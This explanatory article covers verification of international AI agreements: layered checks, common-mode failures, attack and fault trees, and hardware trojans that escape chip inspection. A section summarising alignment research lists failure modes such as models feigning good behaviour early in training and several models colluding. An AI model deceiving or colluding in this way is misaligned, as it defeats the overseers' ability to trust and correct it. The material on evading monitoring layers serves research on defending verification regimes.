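# Common-mode failures and the independence of layers in AI verification

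## What layered AI verification is and what independence means

AI verification means checking whether a government or company keeps the rules it has accepted on developing and using artificial intelligence. Most discussion of it concerns possible agreements between rival states, above all the United States and China, since neither is likely to limit its AI work on the other's word alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives examples of what one party might want to confirm about another: how much computing power it has, the properties of a training run, and whether the developer carried out the specified safety tests. The checks must not expose trade secrets or weaken security.

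Any single method of checking can fail, so most AI verification plans combine several as layers. Chips sign records of what they ran, devices on the cables copy traffic, meters record power, and employees report what they saw. If one method misses a violation, another should catch it. This works only if the methods fail for different reasons. One stolen key, corrupt supplier or design mistake may disable several of them together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure (or common-cause failure), and it makes the system weaker than the number of layers suggests.

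### What the Verifier has to establish

The literature borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, either a company or a government. The Verifier checks that compliance and is either a government agency or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. In an agreement between two rivals, each would be both Prover and Verifier. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has the United States and China each run its own verification effort, alongside a joint technical body that shares everything it learns with both.

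The main source for the idea of layers is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It covers rules on AI models, data and code, but only for large-scale work, which it defines as the computing that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. One such rule might require a developer to test how much each new leading model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to release the model widely only once the risks look manageable.

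The scheme starts from declarations. Organisations that own or use large numbers of AI chips report, in confidence, what they own and what they ran. The Verifier then has to confirm that the declared work is as claimed and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared work. Baker and colleagues split this into four subgoals:

- **1.A** The declared work happened as described. The model really did come from the stated code and data.
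- **1.B** The work, so described, obeys the rules. A perfectly honest declaration can describe a forbidden model.
- **2.A** The known data centres did no large job beyond the declared ones.
- **2.B** There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could do forbidden work.

If all four subgoals hold, the Prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, unless minor violations of several subgoals add up to a major one. The suggested fix is to tighten the threshold for each subgoal. But a Prover needs to violate only one subgoal, and a rational Prover will pick the one where it is least likely to get caught, so the regime is about as good as its weakest subgoal.

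Subgoal 2.B, which concerns hidden capacity, may well be the hard one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of mechanisms for international AI agreements, treats hidden capacity as a separate problem from preventing escape from the control regime and preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources. It criticizes earlier work for not assessing how little computing a violation can require before verification stops being feasible.

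### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a verification layer as a collection of mechanisms, one for each subgoal, that share assumptions and trade-offs, so that a complete layer could verify compliance by itself. They describe six layers.

The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips, such as secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software can sign statements, called attestations, about which code, data and model produced a result, using a private key that the Prover cannot read. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation. However, the evidence comes from the Prover's own chips, which may come from a supplier the Verifier distrusts. The authors also think the security features of current and next-generation chips are unlikely to be robust.

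Network taps are separate devices that log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or perhaps individual chips. The Verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should have produced. Analog sensors, the third layer, measure properties such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Undeclared work would show up in the readings as declared jobs running oddly slowly, chips using more power than those jobs need, or a detailed physical signature that does not fit them. Sensors cannot show whether the Prover described a job honestly, so this layer also includes rerunning random segments of the declared work to check that the results roughly match. The reruns would probably need a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure. Much of the appeal of taps and sensors is that some versions could be added to chips already in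 use.

The other layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected, non-public way to report violations. Interviews might bring out inconsistent stories, and better lie detection might help, though governments could abuse it. National intelligence agencies would contribute human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations. These layers could start soonest because they need little or no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people a violation requires, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. The paper treats satellite images and open-source information as supplements, not as a seventh layer.

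The mechanisms line up with the subgoals as follows.

| Subgoal | On-chip layer | Off-chip layers (taps and sensors) | Personnel layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A Declared work is as described | Signed certificates naming code, data and model | Analysis of tapped traffic; reruns of random segments | Staff reports, interviews, intelligence |
| 1.B Declared work obeys the rules | Evaluations with signed results | Evaluations on separate trusted chips | The same |
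| 2.A No undeclared work in known data centres | Certificates that cover every job | Analysis of tapped traffic; accounting for computing through power and other readings | The same |
| 2.B No hidden data centres | Tamper-proof chips that refuse non-compliant work | Tracking chips from factory to destruction; tamper-proof locked servers | The same |

Baker and colleagues call the six approaches "largely independent" and credit them with "substantial redundancy". Their definition requires a layer to be complete and its mechanisms to resemble one another, but it allows two layers to share parts, suppliers or people. They base their judgement of independence on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Many of the technologies do not exist yet, so the judgement could hardly have come from trials. They also note that locked chips are only partly redundant as an answer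 to hidden data centres, because someone must first find the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, by other means.

Verification doesn't have to be divided into six layers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four ways to verify: human-led audits, software that leaves audit trails, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protections. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. All of these lists are reasonable ways to organise the subject, but none of them establishes which methods would fail together.

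### The product rule

The case for stacking layers is a piece of arithmetic. Call the chance that a layer fails to detect a violation that is taking place its miss probability. If several layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their separate miss probabilities:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times m_3$$

Take three layers that each miss 10% of violations. Out of 1,000 violations the first layer misses 100. The second misses 10 of those 100, and the third misses 1 of the 10. Together they miss 0.1%, so three mediocre layers have become one very good one. (The 10% is a round number chosen for the sum, not anyone's measurement.)

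The second step needs defending because it assumes the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by the first layer doesn't change the probability that the second will miss too. The second layer must do as well on the 100 violations the first missed as it does on violations in general. If whatever caused the first layer to miss those 100 also makes them hard for the second to detect, the second may miss far more than 10 of them. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same violations, so the joint miss probability is 10% and the extra layers catch nothing more.

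The product rule can be badly wrong even when the dependence between layers is far weaker than in the worst case. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% miss probability, and one shared cause makes all three miss the same 1 violation in 100. The joint miss probability is then at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the product rule gives. A reviewer who tests the layers one at a time won't detect this, because each layer's own miss probability is still 10%.

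A common-mode failure occurs when several layers fail from one cause. A single point of failure is a stricter notion, an element whose failure alone defeats every layer. If a stolen signing key defeats three of six layers, that is a common-mode failure, but the key is not a single point of failure because the other three layers still work. The key would be a single point of failure if the regime had only the three layers it defeats.

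The subgoals complicate the sum further. Layers multiply only within a subgoal, and the Prover chooses the subgoal. With independent layers the regime's miss probability is roughly

$$M = \max_s \prod_i m_{i,s}$$

where $m_{i,s}$ is the chance that layer $i$ misses a violation of subgoal $s$. Let the three layers miss 10% everywhere except on hidden data centres, where each misses 40%. A Prover who builds a hidden site escapes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. That is the figure for the regime, and the 0.1% achieved on the other subgoals does not improve it.

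### Cheating Provers and false alarms

A worn sensor or a corrupted log fails whether or not anyone is cheating, but a Prover who means to cheat looks for the failure first and then cheats where it is. This matters even when the layers share nothing. Suppose that 10 of 100 data centres have defective taps and 10 have defective power meters, and that the two sets of faults are independent. On average, one site has both faults, so a violation at a randomly chosen site escapes both devices about 1% of the time. A Prover who knows which site has both faults can put the violation there and escape both devices every time.

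Fault rates measured in ordinary operation are a poor guide to what a determined state could conceal, and Baker and colleagues aim for verification that works against such states. An adversary can also create a shared weakness by corrupting a supplier or recruiting someone with access to several layers, and it has good reason to prefer an attack that works against all of them at once. The Prover's uncertainty helps the Verifier. A Prover may not know which samples the taps will log or which engineer has already talked, and even an unreliable layer can deter violations if the Prover cannot tell when that layer is failing.

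The product rule assumes that the Verifier treats an alarm from any one layer as a detection. Under that policy, each added layer makes missed violations less likely but false alarms more likely. A false alarm occurs when a layer reports a violation by a Prover who is complying. If three independent layers each raise a false alarm in 5% of inspection periods, a compliant Prover faces at least one alarm in about 14% of them. The Verifier could instead require two of the three layers to agree, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.7%. But if each layer has a 10% chance of missing a real violation, this requirement raises the overall chance of missing one from 0.1% to 2.8%.

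A shared cause can also make a false accusation look corroborated. For example, a faulty software update sent to several kinds of device might set off several layers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary pauses of computing clusters, so that an alarm need not be treated as proof of a violation.

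### Agreements and pilots in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international AI agreement with verification is in force. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a dialogue between the United States and China, due to meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) pointed out that neither measure has any verification or enforcement mechanism, and classed both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

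Before the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

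Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI have agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors would answer to the companies that hire them and would give China no way to check anything.

AI verification technology is still at the stage of drafts and test racks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on recording the traffic in and out of AI clusters, describes AI verification as a research agenda that emerged only recently. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* presents a design for rival states as an explicitly provisional draft, published so that specialists would point out its errors. Experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted in 2025 disagreed about whether hardware-based verification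 between states is feasible. Some thought it could reach production at scale with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo's account of its own work. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute's red team, which attacks the mechanisms, also writes the test plan. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* states that the company does not see the plan in advance and that results are to be published even if they are negative. Lucid also offers researchers a site in Sunnyvale, California, which its *AI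 Infrastructure Field Guide* describes as one installed cabinet, with AI chips under consideration but not guaranteed. By contrast, the agreements that Baker and colleagues have in mind would cover clusters of thousands of chips, run by a Prover with a state's resources for defeating the checks.

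## Mapping what the layers share

In a verification regime with six layers, it may take six separate failures for a violation to go undetected, or only one. To find out which, a reviewer lists what each layer relies on, draws a tree of the ways to defeat all the layers, and uses it to find the smallest combinations of failures that would do so. Any single failure that would defeat every layer is the first priority for repair. Nuclear safety engineers and computer security specialists each developed a version of this method, and it applies to AI verification with few changes.

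### Listing the dependencies

A dependency is anything whose failure or corruption could make a layer miss a violation. Most fall into six categories: suppliers, keys, data paths, people, analysis software and assumptions. For a network tap, the dependencies might include the company that made its processor, the key that signs its logs, the site network that carries the logs out, the technicians who installed it, and the program that compares the traffic with the declared job.

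Assumptions are the easiest to leave out of the map. Baker and colleagues point out that taps work only if the Verifier can limit how much data bypasses them through side channels. They suggest inspections, cameras and physical barriers for this. The tap therefore depends on the cameras too, but examining the device alone would not reveal this.

The list of what the layers share has to stop somewhere. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates the decision of where to draw the system's outer boundary from the decision of how finely to divide what lies inside it. In its example of a desk telephone, the analyst can stop at the telephone if the bell is too quiet, but static on the line calls for a look at the wires outside. Whether to go down to the individual screws is a separate choice.

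For a verification stack, the outer boundary determines whether the list includes the foundry (the factory that makes the chips) and its suppliers. The level of detail matters just as much, because two trusted clusters can look separate until the reviewer lists their operating systems and finds the same one in both. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who lack the time or money for a wide boundary to narrow it and expect less from the analysis. So a reviewer who stops at the foundry shouldn't claim that the layers have independent supply chains.

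The lists then go into a dependency matrix, with one row for each dependency and one column for each layer. A dependency marked in several columns could cause a common-mode failure, and one marked in every column could be a single point of failure.

### From a tree to minimal cut sets

The matrix shows only one failure at a time. Two elements that each defeat a different half of the layers both look tolerable in it, but together they defeat every layer. A tree shows such combinations.

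*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and divides it into the ways of reaching it. At an OR node, any one branch is enough. A burglar can open a safe, for example, by picking the lock, cutting through the door or learning the combination. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar has to listen and also get the owner to say it aloud. A fault tree has the same structure, but its root is an unwanted event that may also happen by accident.

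In AI verification, the root is "every layer misses the violation". An AND node sits beneath it because all the layers have to fail, and each layer has an OR node beneath it with that layer's dependencies. Schneier gives each attack goal its own tree, though trees may share branches, so a regime with the four subgoals of Baker and colleagues needs four trees.

Fault trees have a long record in nuclear power. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 manual as the leading technical source on the method for two decades after its publication. At NASA itself, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Parties to an AI agreement may likewise be tempted to stop mapping what their verification layers share if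 an early map is unwelcome.

The reviewer derives the minimal cut sets from the tree. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, a help page for engineering software, defines these as the smallest sets of events that bring about the root event if they all occur. "Smallest" means that every event in the set is needed. If any one is removed, the rest leave at least one layer working.

Take a stack of three layers. An attacker can defeat chip attestation by corrupting foundry F or stealing signing key K. The network tap fails if the attacker corrupts F, the trusted cluster T that analyses the logs, or the site network S that carries them. The power sensor has a processor from the same foundry and sends its readings over the same network to the same cluster, so it too fails with F, T or S. All three layers fail when

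$$(F \lor K) \land (F \lor T \lor S) \land (F \lor T \lor S)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The last two brackets are identical, so one of them can go. As far as these causes are concerned, the sensor adds nothing to the tap, and the three layers amount to two.

F appears in both remaining brackets, so corrupting F is enough on its own. Without F, the attacker needs K for the first bracket and either T or S for the second. The minimal cut sets are

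$$\{F\},\ \{K,T\},\ \{K,S\}$$

The pair {F, K} also defeats every layer, but it isn't minimal, because F would have done so without K.

The single-member set {F} comes first for repair. Suppose the designers move the sensor's processor to a second foundry, G. The last bracket becomes (G ∨ T ∨ S), and the minimal cut sets become

$$\{F,T\},\ \{F,S\},\ \{K,T\},\ \{K,S\},\ \{F,G\}$$

An attacker who corrupts F now defeats attestation and the tap, but must also corrupt G, T or S to defeat the sensor. The list has grown from three sets to five, but every set now has two members, so no single point of failure remains.

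The order of repairs matters. If the designers had begun by giving the sensor its own trusted cluster, U, and left its processor at foundry F, the sets would have been {F}, {K, S} and {K, T, U}. The second cluster would have cost a lot of money, and F alone would still have defeated everything. If they add U after the move to G, the sets are {F, S}, {K, S}, {F, G}, {F, U}, {K, T, G} and {K, T, U}. Two of the six sets now have three members, and the site network S appears in two of the four remaining pairs, so it is a sensible place to look next.

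Each of these changes requires a new tree. Vesely and colleagues make this a general rule, because a modified system is a different system with its own failures. Foundry G, for example, may bring its own firmware and update key.

### What an attack costs

The size of a cut set is only a rough guide to how hard the attack would be. Schneier attaches costs to the tree, where an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Suppose, for illustration, that the Prover's costs are 10 units for either foundry, 4 for K, 9 for T and 7 for S. In the original stack, the cheapest attack is F alone, at 10. The move to G removes this single point of failure but raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only one unit, to 11 for {K, S}.

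Something similar happens with Schneier's safe. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, and the bribe needed rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack still costs only $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing him.

Adding up the cost of defeating each layer gives a wrong answer when layers share elements. The cheapest attack on attestation costs 4, and the cheapest attacks on the tap and the sensor cost 7 each, for a total of 18. But this total counts the cost of corrupting the same network twice, and it misses the attack through F, which costs 10. To avoid both errors, the reviewer should derive the minimal cut sets first and then calculate the cost of each one.

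The prices depend on the attacker, as Schneier stresses. Most criminals could not corrupt a chip factory, but a government may be able to order a factory on its territory to cooperate. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of a hardware vendor colluding with a Prover from the same country. For such a Prover, F might cost close to nothing. This is a strong reason to deal with {F} even when a two-member set has a lower estimated price.

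### Auditing the six layers

Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent, but their appendices contain much of the evidence for a more cautious view. On security, they write that many mechanisms "face shared challenges, which may be amenable to shared solutions". Each technical mechanism has to be secure at every level, including the Verifier's application, the operating system, the firmware and the hardware. Those who might corrupt a mechanism include software vendors and the companies that design, manufacture and assemble the chips.

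Sharing a solution across several layers saves effort, but it also makes those layers depend on the same component. One candidate is a small open-source hypervisor, the software that keeps programs on one machine apart. Such hypervisors can have tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions, so experts have a better chance of checking them thoroughly. But if the Prover's AI servers and the trusted cluster run the same hypervisor, any flaw the experts miss will be in both.

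The matrix below follows from the designs that Baker and colleagues describe. "Depends" marks entries that turn on a choice they leave open.

| Dependency | On-chip | Network taps | Sensors and reruns | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and maker of the AI chips | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| Trusted cluster | Depends | Depends | Likely | No | No | No |
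| Seals, cameras and inspections against tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tests for forbidden properties (subgoal 1.B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff who know of the violation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The trusted cluster is the most important element that the technical layers share. Tap logs and sensor readings need to be analyzed, and declared work rerun, on chips that both sides trust. Secured chips at the Prover's site could do some of this, but a separate cluster is more likely, especially for the sensor layer. The on-chip layer may also use the cluster. In one version of that layer, the Prover's chips sign a record of their work, and the Verifier later checks the record on a trusted cluster. The on-chip layer then shares a dependency with the taps and sensors. The alternative is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets several parties run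 an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing one another's secrets, but this makes the layer rely more heavily on the chips.

The off-chip layers may also depend on the chips they are supposed to monitor. The Verifier may want to use the same kind of chip as the Prover to rerun declared work faithfully, and a backdoor in the chip's design would then be in the trusted cluster too. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could defeat the purpose of off-chip checks. They suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware, or modelling the chip's behaviour and comparing it with physical measurements. A third option, emulating the chip in software, takes around 10,000 times as much computing, according to one of their interviewees, and so would work only at very small scales.

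Some of the checks depend on each other. Sensors measure how much computing took place, and the Verifier compares this with the amount the declared jobs needed. The comparison is sound only if the declarations are true, which the reruns are meant to establish. The reruns are in turn harder to fool if the Prover has no spare computing to prepare a fake record, and the sensors are meant to rule out that spare capacity. If the Prover finds a way to inflate the computing attributed to declared jobs, both checks are weaker, because the Prover can use the surplus for undeclared work or to forge the record.

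The row for tests concerns rules about what a model may be or do. Taps and power meters can't measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Every technical layer relies on evaluations for that subgoal, and the two off-chip layers would have to share theirs. Baker and colleagues propose using different test datasets on and off the chip, which would help with a badly chosen dataset but not if nobody knew how to test for the property.

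One layer can also interfere with another without any attack. Confidential Computing may encrypt the data that passes between chips, which would make the data unreadable through a tap. Either the Verifier would need access to the decryption keys within a protected setting, or the Prover would have to keep the feature off except for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware. Better computer security for AI could likewise make it harder for intelligence agencies to collect evidence by hacking. A map that records only broken parts would omit both problems, because every part is working as designed.

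The three personnel layers rely on the same workforce for information, so all three may miss a violation known only to a few loyal employees. Intelligence agencies are partly independent because they also have technical sources.

On these findings, three failures are enough to defeat all six layers for subgoal 2.A (undeclared work in a known data centre), assuming that the trusted cluster checks the signed chip records. Corrupting the cluster defeats the three technical layers. Keeping the violation within a small loyal group defeats the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the human side of intelligence. Keeping foreign agencies out of the Prover's networks and communications defeats the rest of the intelligence layer. If the Verifier instead checks the chip records through Confidential Computing, the Prover has to break the on-chip layer separately, raising the number of failures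 needed to four.

Baker and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the personnel layers also protect the technical ones. To corrupt a chip or a monitoring device, the Prover needs people to find the flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter a design, and any of them might talk. This makes each technical failure harder to arrange in secret, but it also means that a Prover who can keep staff silent can defeat the technical layers more easily. The layers can therefore fairly be called "largely independent" in only some of the designs that fit the six-layer scheme. Whether they can depends on choices made after the layers are listed, such as where to analyse the logs and whose chips to use.

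### A dependency matrix for alignment techniques

AI alignment researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, have the same problem with stacked safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) reviewed the literature to judge whether each of seven alignment techniques was prone to each of seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

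The failure modes are as follows. Developers may be unwilling or unable to pay for the technique or accept a loss of performance. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to feign good behaviour, or several models may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may produce bad behaviour in many other areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be little easier than doing it. Good behaviour learned in training may generalise badly to new situations.

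| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes marked in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the better ones | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs by written principles | The five for human feedback, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
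| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust a model's internal activity | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined skill trains a stronger one | High cost, bad generalisation |

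Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, which Dung and Mai trace to the standard training process that all three build on and to their reliance on judging being easier than doing. If a developer stacks these three, any one of five conditions might make them all fail. Bad generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. It is the only clear failure mode that debate and representation engineering share, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often but differently over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. The same advice could help someone choose a fourth verification layer.

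Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and the selection incomplete, and they based the marks more on argument than on measurement. A mark means that failure is a real possibility under that condition, so three marks in a column don't show that three techniques would fail on the same occasion. The marks also depend on judgement. In the matrix, iterated amplification has no marks for early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that its AIs may be prone to both. Marking both would double the technique's total from two to four. Reviewers of a matrix should therefore ask for the reasoning behind each cell, including the unmarked ones. Verification has an advantage here because a reviewer can check from contracts and shipping records which foundry made a sensor's processor, whereas early deception in future models remains a hypothesis.

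### How maps go wrong

A dependency that nobody listed won't appear in any cut set, and the arithmetic will show no sign that it is missing. One warning sign is that two supposedly separate layers fail at the same time. If the tap logs and the power readings from one site both stop on the same night, the layers share something, even if the map shows no connection. Another warning sign is an empty list of assumptions. Schneier uses attack trees to make assumptions explicit. For example, the security of the email encryption program PGP might depend on nobody being able to bribe its programmers. A map of a verification regime should list several assumptions of this kind.

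Reporting only the value at the root of each component's attack tree can hide elements that the layers share. Schneier recommends this practice for other purposes, noting that specialists can build the trees separately and that whoever assembles the whole needs only the root values. It suits rival states, since a chip expert could report how hard a device is to defeat without revealing how to do it. But a root value doesn't identify the elements beneath it. In the worked example, the specialists would report the three layers as "4, 7 and 7", and nobody could tell from those figures that F lies beneath all three. The specialists also have to report at least which suppliers, keys, networks and people each component relies on, perhaps in coded form.

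The same error can occur with suppliers of suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a narrow chip supply chain in which TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, dominates the advanced packaging used in leading AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. This concentration makes chips easier to track, because there are few places to watch, but it also makes the layers less independent. Suppose that foundries F and G in the worked example both send their chips to one packaging company, H, and that H could tamper with them. The set {H} then defeats all three layers, so the system again has a single point of failure.

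The reviewer can find the error by tracing each part back one more tier and seeing the same company in two branches. A shared company isn't enough to establish a common-mode failure, so the reviewer also has to ask what that company could do to make both layers miss a violation. A packaging firm handles the finished chip, so it is much closer to any particular circuit than the maker of a lithography machine is. A simple power sensor may also avoid the problem by using an older kind of chip that needs neither advanced packaging nor high-bandwidth memory.

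Designers who draw the tree on their own tend to fill it with attacks they have already thought of. Schneier observes that people worried about the length of PGP's encryption key, when an attacker could far more easily record the user's keystrokes. Vesely and colleagues caricature the same habit in Professor Jones, an expert who pursues one fascinating question after another within his specialty and has strayed far from the essential information by the time the decision is due. If a tree has forty branches on cryptography and only one on the maintenance contractor, a specialist like Jones probably helped draw it.

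Schneier's remedy is to give the tree to someone else, let that person add branches, and repeat the process, over several months if necessary. If each new reader still finds a way to defeat two layers at once, the map isn't ready to support a claim of independence. The claim becomes stronger when several readers from different backgrounds find nothing in a row. Finding such a range of readers takes some effort in AI verification. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that most of their measures were slight variants of the same approaches. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. People who wrote those proposals may well overlook the same branches as the designers, so at least some readers should come from outside the field, such as chip-factory engineers, data-centre technicians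 or people who have smuggled goods past inspectors.

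## One chip factory behind several layers

A data centre's AI chips, the processors in its network taps and the controllers in its power sensors may carry three brand names and still come from one factory. Few chip designers own a factory, and they depend on outside partners to keep costs down, as Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers explain in *Integrity at Every Link*. A typical designer licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, such as a memory controller or an encryption unit, combines them with its own circuits, and sends the layout to a foundry as a file. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging house then mounts each piece of finished silicon, called a die, in a casing that connects it to a circuit board. Someone could introduce a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit, at any of these stages. The risk is greater in early design and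 manufacture than later in a chip's life, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from NIST, the US standards agency.

Buyers of the most advanced chips have almost no choice of factory. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic (the chips that do the computing), and no other company comes close to its scale or yield in advanced packaging. A tap processor that has to keep up with fast network links may also need an advanced process, and would then probably come from the same foundry as the AI chips it monitors. A sensor controller can be much simpler, so using the same foundry for it would be an oversight rather than a necessity. The on-chip layer has the least choice of foundry. Anyone who accepts a chip's attestation is trusting the chip's manufacturer, as Bellemare points out in *Research Directions for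 Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024).

To defeat every layer, a corrupt foundry has to insert three different trojans, because the AI chip, the tap and the sensor have different circuits. Finding any one of them would cast doubt on everything else from that factory. If each trojan has an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance that someone finds at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The single-member cut set {F} in the earlier example is a worst case, in which the foundry can alter all three products without getting caught.

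A licensed circuit block may be more dangerous to share than a factory, because one malicious change goes into every product that uses the block. Designers get little information about the security of the blocks they license, according to an expert in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. Comparing the chip with its design won't reveal the change, since the design already contains it.

Verification hardware might itself be a third-party block added to a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks that stop an AI chip from working without a valid licence. Modern chips already contain many third-party blocks, so adding another would be standard procedure. The proposal relies on massive redundancy to withstand physical attacks, but copies of one block share any flaw in its design. The paper also suggests several variants of the block, which would help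 only against flaws that the variants don't have in common.

### Hardware trojans and the checks they escape

A buyer can check a finished chip in three main ways. Functional testing feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Side-channel testing measures its power draw, timing or emissions and compares them with those of a chip known to be good. Physical inspection compares images of the circuit with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. Every class of trojan in the table can escape at least one of these checks.

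| Class of trojan | What the attacker changes | Checks it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Added or altered logic | Gates, the small circuits that carry out logical operations | Functional tests, if only a rare input sets it off; side-channel tests, if it is small; imaging, if a new gate looks like the old one |
| Dopant-level change | The impurities that control how a transistor conducts, while the visible layout stays the same | Ordinary imaging; functional tests, if the attacker designs it to pass them |
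| Analog trigger | A tiny added circuit that responds to electrical effects outside the chip's digital logic | Functional tests; side-channel tests; less detailed imaging |
| Substituted die | The whole die inside the package | Every check carried out before packaging |

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described dopant-level trojans in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). Yang, Hicks and colleagues demonstrated a trojan with an analog trigger in *A2* (2016). A program with no special privileges could set off the trojan and then take control of the processor. Functional tests are poorly suited to finding these trojans because they check that a chip does what its designers intended and reveal little about what else it does.

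The other checks also have limits, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes several of them. Side-channel tests can typically find a trojan only if it is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with a billion gates, they might therefore miss a trojan of fewer than about 100,000 gates. Designers can build trojan detectors into the chip, but the same foundry makes the detector and could disable it, so the chip and its monitor could both fail from the same cause. Electron microscopes can in theory reveal dopant-level changes, but this is extremely difficult in practice on large modern chips. Good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, already cost 16 times as much as images of a metal wiring layer.

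A substituted die is different because the foundry may have done nothing wrong. The packaging house, or someone with access to it, makes the switch, so adding a second foundry doesn't protect against substitution if both foundries' dies go to the same packaging house.

### Taking chips apart

Detailed physical inspection destroys the chip. Technicians polish or etch away its layers one at a time, which is known as delayering, and photograph each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then lines up the images with the layout and looks for differences.

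Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) ran one of the few public trials of this kind of inspection, using four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, creating 40 small differences between designs and chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what they were looking for or where. They found 37, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which came from the newest generation and had the finest features. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip's logic.

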